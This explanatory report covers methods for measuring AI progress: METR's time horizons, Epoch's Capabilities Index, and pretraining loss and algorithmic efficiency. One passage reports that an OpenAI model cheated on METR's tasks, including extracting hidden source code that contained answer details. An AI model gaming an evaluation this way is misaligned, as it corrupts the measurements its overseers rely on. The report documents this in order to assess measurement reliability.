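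For *q* = 50%, the logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For *q* = 80%, the logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

On the original set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures collected by LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.56 and α at about 4.0. The curve predicts success on 89% of ten-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extended to shorter tasks, it gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

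The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a few minutes to a work week

The first five estimates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a newer set of tasks, so the value for GPT-5 is higher than the one above. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher. The last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

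| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
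| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew about 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, or one doubling every four and a half months. The intervals are wide at the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than most of the tasks tested, and a few more failures would change the estimate by many hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

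Two evaluations in June produced no usable time horizon. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how well reviewers detected runs with cheating and how they scored those runs.

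METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The newest estimate in the press is that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to the news site The Information.

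### Did the doubling time fall?

The original paper found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted a possible acceleration in 2024, to a doubling every four months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Some other measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, also began rising faster in 2024.

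Then METR changed its tasks. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228 instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of these. It also moved the tests to different software. METR compared the trends on the old and new versions:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
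|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row didn't change, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and used their original estimates in both columns. In the other rows, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, even though no models were added. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But both versions show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period, so changing the tasks doesn't fully explain the acceleration.

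The scale itself may account for some of the apparent speed of progress. The logistic curve assumes that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, which could have made progress look faster than it was.

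The later rise took place entirely above the easy stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, a doubling time of just under four months. This estimate rests on only two models, both with wide confidence intervals.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several variations. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No variation changed the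 doubling time by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled contractors, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the slope would be wrong as well.

Some accounts of recursive self-improvement predict hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling is faster than the last. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. That test predates most of the recent fast growth. The doubling time has since become shorter than the historical seven months, but the 3.6 months reported in November is no shorter than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) measured since 2024. These two figures show no sign of a gradual acceleration, but they come from different tasks and can't rule one out.

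A faster rise in time horizons wouldn't show what caused it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Computers can also check the answers to METR's original tasks, so developers could have sped up the trend by spending more on reinforcement learning, without AI doing any of their research.

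### Extrapolating to a work month

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. If the horizon was 16 hours in the middle of March 2026, reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) doublings, which is 3.4. At 105 days per doubling, close to the recent pace, that takes about a year. At the older pace of seven months, it takes about two years. Repeating the calculation for both ends of the interval on Mythos Preview gives these dates:

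| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | At 105 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | August 2026 | February 2027 |

Uncertainty about the starting point moves the date by about nine months at the faster pace and 19 months at the slower one. The interval for the starting point spans 2.7 doublings, and each doubling takes longer at the slower pace. All six dates also assume a constant pace, and the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that assumption.

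The November reports of a horizon of about a week make September, one of the six dates, unlikely. The horizon would have passed a month by then if it had been 55 hours in March and doubled every 105 days. Starting from 16 hours, the faster pace would have given 83 hours by 20 November and the slower pace 36 hours. A 40-hour week is closer to the slower projection, but this is weak evidence that progress slowed, because the faster pace gives 44 hours when starting from 8.5 hours. METR had also changed the tasks again, and Astra came out some time before the update, so its horizon should be plotted at an earlier date. If the horizon was 40 hours in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a month around July 2027.

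### Whether a long horizon amounts to AGI

Common definitions of AGI are based on economic work, efficient learning or a profile of human abilities, and none of them includes a task length. Anyone who equates AGI with a one-month time horizon is therefore adding their own threshold, and needs to justify choosing a month rather than a week or a year.

An AI with a one-month horizon could not necessarily do a month of an employee's job. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many jobs consist largely of short tasks and are hard because they require knowledge of the organization, its people and earlier decisions. METR's contractors start with little of that context, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The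 tasks also don't require a model to remember anything from one run to the next, so a model could have a week-long horizon and still score zero on the test of long-term memory storage that GPT-5 failed.

The choice of tasks is another obstacle. METR's cross-domain study estimated horizons on nine benchmarks, including ones for science, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Growth rates were broadly similar, but the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A reported time horizon therefore applies to a particular collection of tasks, not to AI in general. If a definition of AGI requires breadth, the shortest horizons matter more than the longest.

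Automatic grading probably makes even the software results look better than they are. METR's *Notes* summarize a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. The November update included some tasks that need human judgement to grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized claims about AI progress, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures.

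Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For the same models, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can grade, while actual research is messier.

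The comparison has two weaknesses. METR had not measured horizons for these models, so Naam estimated them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection that Naam's essay addresses. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Either problem could exaggerate the gap, but the ratio is above 30, so a gap would remain even if the exaggeration were considerable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

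The headline horizon also differs from useful work in the reliability it requires. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has grown large in hours, though the ratio between them may not have changed. GPT-5's two horizons differed by a factor of 5.5, or slightly under two hours. If that factor holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of only about seven. METR describes the trends at the two levels as very similar, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a single β for all models predicts results better than a separate β for each, which implies a constant factor. At 105 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about eight and a half months. That delay would matter to anyone planning to rely on the systems, but it doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving.

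### Why people prefer hours to percentages

Many of these objections apply equally to ordinary benchmarks, which also favour narrow, gradable tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed the time horizon partly to get around benchmark saturation, and partly because no single benchmark can meaningfully compare very weak and very strong models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and its much later o1. GPT-2 scores zero on a test hard enough for o1. Task length puts both models on one scale, and researchers can extend that scale by adding longer tasks.

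Hours also have a meaning outside the test. An outsider can't tell which jobs a model can now do from an increase from 60% to 70% on a coding benchmark, but can get at least a rough idea from an increase from one hour to five hours. Cotra considers task length the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Nguyen and Fithian, despite their criticisms, consider the use of human time the method's key idea. They contrast it with Epoch's index, which can combine many more benchmarks but has units that are harder to interpret. They recommend publishing each horizon with a plot of how task length relates to difficulty for AI, so that readers can see where a doubling means less.

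Forecasters can also use time horizons to make predictions that later measurements can contradict. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative. The work week reported in November is close to that 40-hour mark. Other forecasters use horizons to predict when AI research will be automated, which requires assumptions about how much of that research resembles METR's tasks.

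## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than METR's time horizon. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 existing benchmarks into one number, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science, common sense and other subjects. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones become saturated, so the index can track progress for longer than any single benchmark.

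### Linking models through shared tests

The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school and intelligence tests, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. They give each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is:

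score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a steep benchmark, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. Such a benchmark separates similar models well but saturates quickly.

Suppose model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard test, and model B took both. The easy test has a difficulty of 0, and both tests have a steepness of 1.

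| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Rearranging the formula gives ability minus difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)). A's 50% on the easy test gives 0, and B's 88% gives 2. B's 27% on the hard test gives −1, so B is one unit below the hard test's difficulty, which must be 3. C's 73% on the hard test gives +1, so C's ability is 4. B's two scores make it possible to compare A and C, which have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one.

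Four scores are too few to determine the steepness of the hard test. If its steepness were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put the test's difficulty at 2.5 and C's ability at 3, only half as far above B as before. Scores from other models that took both tests would determine the steepness.

Real models provide many such links. According to Epoch AI, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on mock papers for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced problems, which is evidence that FrontierMath is much harder. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Their program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force abilities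 to rise steadily over time.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its guide to the index. Both fixed points are AI models and the scale has no maximum, so no value marks human-level performance, and a record score can only show that a model is the best so far, not that it is AGI.

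Giving each model a single number is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A model's score therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. Each benchmark counts once, however many questions it has, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

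### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress by fitting two connected straight lines to the best scores over time. The lines met in April 2024, and the later one was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. They also tested the procedure on synthetic data with no acceleration, where it produced a false detection 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study.

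Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes, but even the lower end is a speed-up. When Epoch resampled the data, a two-line fit outperformed a single line 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the size of the penalty for extra complexity. Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth curve.

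The interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in September 2024, just after the interval ends. Reasoning models may still have caused the break, because the method could date it too early. It fits two lines that must meet at the break. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the steeper line can only fit the jump by starting before it.

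Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) no longer requires the lines to meet. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

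On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the data best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether growth sped up once or has kept speeding up. The result held when the researchers filled in values for the days between releases, which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

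WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

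Using data up to the beginning of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two lines cross in February 2024 if they are extended backwards. This supports the idea that a jump in September 2024 could produce an apparent break in April of that year.

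These results are evidence for a slope claim, but they offer little support for RSI as the cause. As with time horizons, heavier use of reinforcement learning could explain the change, as could letting models do more computation for each answer, which developers began at about the same time. Epoch also describes the growth since then as linear, whereas one might expect an accelerating feedback loop to keep increasing the slope.

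### The best scores in late 2026

Each model in this table set a record when it came out. The scores come from Epoch AI, except the last, which comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
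| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The record before Claude Fable 5.2 was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, level with Claude Fable 5.1. (Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*.)

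Fable 5.2's score of 174 is high even for the faster trend. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, predicted a score of about 168 for early November. It gave a 90% chance that the next record-setting model would score between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. GPT-6 Astra was also above the line, but by less.

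Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but add that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. If the trend hadn't changed, about one record in twenty would still land above the range. Shortly before publishing the score, Epoch also switched to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, enough to change which side of the boundary a score of 174 falls on.

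### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

All of these slopes depend on a point being worth the same everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability meets this condition. Degrees Celsius meet it, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, but exam marks usually don't. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

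How fast AI appears to improve depends on the scale used, as an invented example shows. Five models come out a year apart, each scoring 10 points more than the last on an index. The table converts their scores to two other scales. The first is the length of task a model can complete, which doubles with every five index points. This is roughly how the ECI compared with METR's time horizon when Epoch launched the index. The last column gives their scores on a single benchmark, using the S-shaped curve from the formula above.

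| Year | Index | Task length | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 minute | 27% |
| 1 | 130 | 4 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 140 | 16 minutes | 73% |
| 3 | 150 | 64 minutes | 88% |
| 4 | 160 | 256 minutes | 95% |

The models gain 20 points on the index in the first two years and 20 in the next two, so progress on this scale is steady. Measured by task length, progress is 16 times as fast in the second half, with an increase of 15 minutes followed by one of 240. Measured by benchmark score, it slows by about half, from a gain of 46 percentage points to one of 22. The models and their order are the same in every column. The conversions between the scales are monotone, which means that a higher value on one scale is always a higher value on the others, but they stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

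Measuring capability in a unit as concrete as hours doesn't solve the problem. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier advance. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data on older models made the estimate unreliable. Lewis argues that the sizes of the gaps come from modelling assumptions and needn't match anyone's impressions.

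One such assumption is the curve that converts scores into abilities. It makes the step from 27% to 50% equal to the step from 50% to 73%, but another curve could make them unequal. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which curve is right. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because reasonable curves give broadly the same results.

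Lewis is more concerned that people design benchmarks to suit current models. If new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, models could keep producing the same pattern of scores while progress slowed. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

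This could affect the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The change in tests could therefore have favoured the newest models and made their lead look larger. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a setting in Epoch's program that pulls steepness towards zero. In the example with three models, making the hard test steeper put C closer to B for the same scores, so if the index underestimates the steepness of new benchmarks, it exaggerates the gaps between new models.

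METR's time horizon also showed an acceleration at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation. Lewis argues that the time horizon may share the flaw, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and the leading models moved from the first set to the second in 2024. WeirdML V2, which doesn't combine task sets this way, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls the case for this explanation far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become steeper while the formula corrected for it properly, and older benchmarks may look less steep because most recent models score near the maximum on them.

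### What survives a change of scale

A monotone transformation of the scale doesn't change the models' ranking, or the probabilities that Epoch's new method gives for one model being more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities still depend on the choice of benchmarks and the statistical model.

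Delays measured in months are equally safe to use, because they don't depend on the size of a point. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, scores about the same in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. To calculate that delay, a researcher finds when a closed model first reached the same score.

A smooth change of scale doesn't move the date of a sharp break in an index's growth. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year up to a certain day and by 12 points a year afterwards. A smooth conversion stretches the scale by the same factor just before and just after that day, so growth immediately after it is still twice as fast as growth immediately before. But the ratio between growth rates averaged over several years can change, as the invented series shows. With only 17 records, it is also hard to tell a sharp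 break from a gradual bend, which a change of scale can straighten. A kink in the scale itself can create a break where there was none, which Lewis suspects happened in 2024.

Comparisons within one scale remain useful even if a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of general ability, as long as writers name the scale. Readers can check the claim that the best ECI score rose 85% faster after April 2024, and they can test a forecast of 168 for November. They can also convert differences in ECI back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

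In its guide to the index, Epoch makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, and that the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, but maintains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis compares the linearity claim to asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145, which the test's designers settled by convention.

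The index's results don't depend much on several of the choices behind it, which is its best defence. When Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the median yearly rise in the best score was 0.54 in their original units, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also changed little. They found that models scored only slightly higher on benchmarks that AI companies publicize than on ones the companies ignore, and the difference was not statistically significant. The index also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

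These checks make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks produced the whole trend. They are less useful for testing Lewis's explanation of the break, because the newer benchmarks still favour reasoning after some are removed at random. A better check would give the same broad set of questions to many models from before and after 2024. WeirdML V2 is the closest to this of Epoch's four measures. Its lack of acceleration supports Lewis's explanation, but one narrow benchmark with a year of earlier results isn't enough to show whether Lewis is right.

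## Pretraining loss, compute and algorithmic progress

Lewis's main worry about the Epoch index is that people design benchmarks to suit current models. Pretraining loss largely avoids this problem because nobody has to write questions. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is the model's average error on text that wasn't in its training data, so lower is better.

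AI companies rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In OpenAI's post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of text (Pachocki, 2026). Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, since a program can give short codes to the tokens it predicts are likely. Pachocki considers progress in training better compressors the key to understanding advances in AI.

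### From probabilities to a scaling law

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, takes its negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

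| Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| really | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 |
| Average | | 1.77 |

The average, 1.77, is the loss, also called the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.77, or about 5.9, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Researchers can forecast a model's loss from its training compute with a formula called a scaling law:

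L = E + A / C^a

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and *a* are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. Only the second term shrinks as compute grows, and it does so slowly because *a* is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from their results and measured an exponent of 0.093. They cite an earlier study that found 0.154 using different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens.

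Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.9 and its developer uses 4.1 times as much compute each year, with no other improvements:

| Year | Compute | Loss (*a* = 0.093) | Fall during the year | Fall if *a* = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.90 | | |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.78 | 0.123 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 17 | 2.67 | 0.108 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 69 | 2.57 | 0.095 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 283 | 2.49 | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 1,159 | 2.42 | 0.073 | 0.082 |

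Compute grows exponentially, but the loss falls by less every year. With the smaller exponent, the developer would have to multiply compute by 4.1 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.8 in the third to keep the loss falling by 0.123 a year. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the smaller exponent and 90 times as much with the larger one.

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the loss falls at a rate of *a*(L − E) ln *g* per year. L − E shrinks as the model improves, so the loss curve flattens unless *g* rises or training methods improve. A loss curve that steepens is therefore more surprising than a compute curve that does.

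### How fast compute and algorithms have improved

Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues give a similar figure, fourfold a year, for the largest training runs.

Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, is harder to measure than compute itself. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of past models. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 in total over the decade or so to 2023.

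This kind of estimate is a residual. Researchers work out how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. A residual includes everything the researchers didn't measure, and it doesn't identify which inventions were responsible.

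To identify the innovations behind algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues removed one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 22-fold, but the innovations together gave only an eightfold gain because some of their effects overlap. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

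Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as models get bigger. The main one is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Transformers have a steeper scaling law, so their advantage widens with compute. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 350-fold from the switch. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a further 3.7-fold gain.

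With these included, the total is 3,360-fold (about 2.1-fold a year), still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain the difference. The extrapolation might also be wrong, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Or the 2024 estimate could be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for the correlation between a model's compute and its measured efficiency might reduce that estimate about tenfold.

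The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. "Mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A company might build such models for several years, using more compute each time but inventing nothing new. Compared with ordinary transformers, its models would stay twice as efficient, so the rate of progress would be zero. Compared with LSTMs, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year, because the same design has a bigger advantage over LSTMs at each new scale. Both rates are correct, but only the first reflects the company's lack of new algorithms.

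The training data is another source of disagreement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. They compared the models on multiple-choice tests rather than loss, because loss unfairly favors models trained on text that resembles the test text. They think data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

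Forecasters often combine the two trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows 8.6-fold on the lower estimate of algorithmic progress and nearly 12-fold on the higher. At either rate, the loss falls faster than it would from compute growth alone, but its curve still flattens because the growth is exponential.

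Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency implies that a hundredfold improvement in algorithms is as good as a hundredfold increase in compute. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems that invented better algorithms quickly would therefore raise effective compute rapidly, even at a company that bought no more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that the formula is wrong if new algorithms work mainly at large scale. In the extreme case it describes, better algorithms bring proportionate gains only up to a limit set by the available compute, and further improvements don't help until the company has more. Evidence from transformers supports a milder version of this, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that simply speed up a past rate of algorithmic progress.

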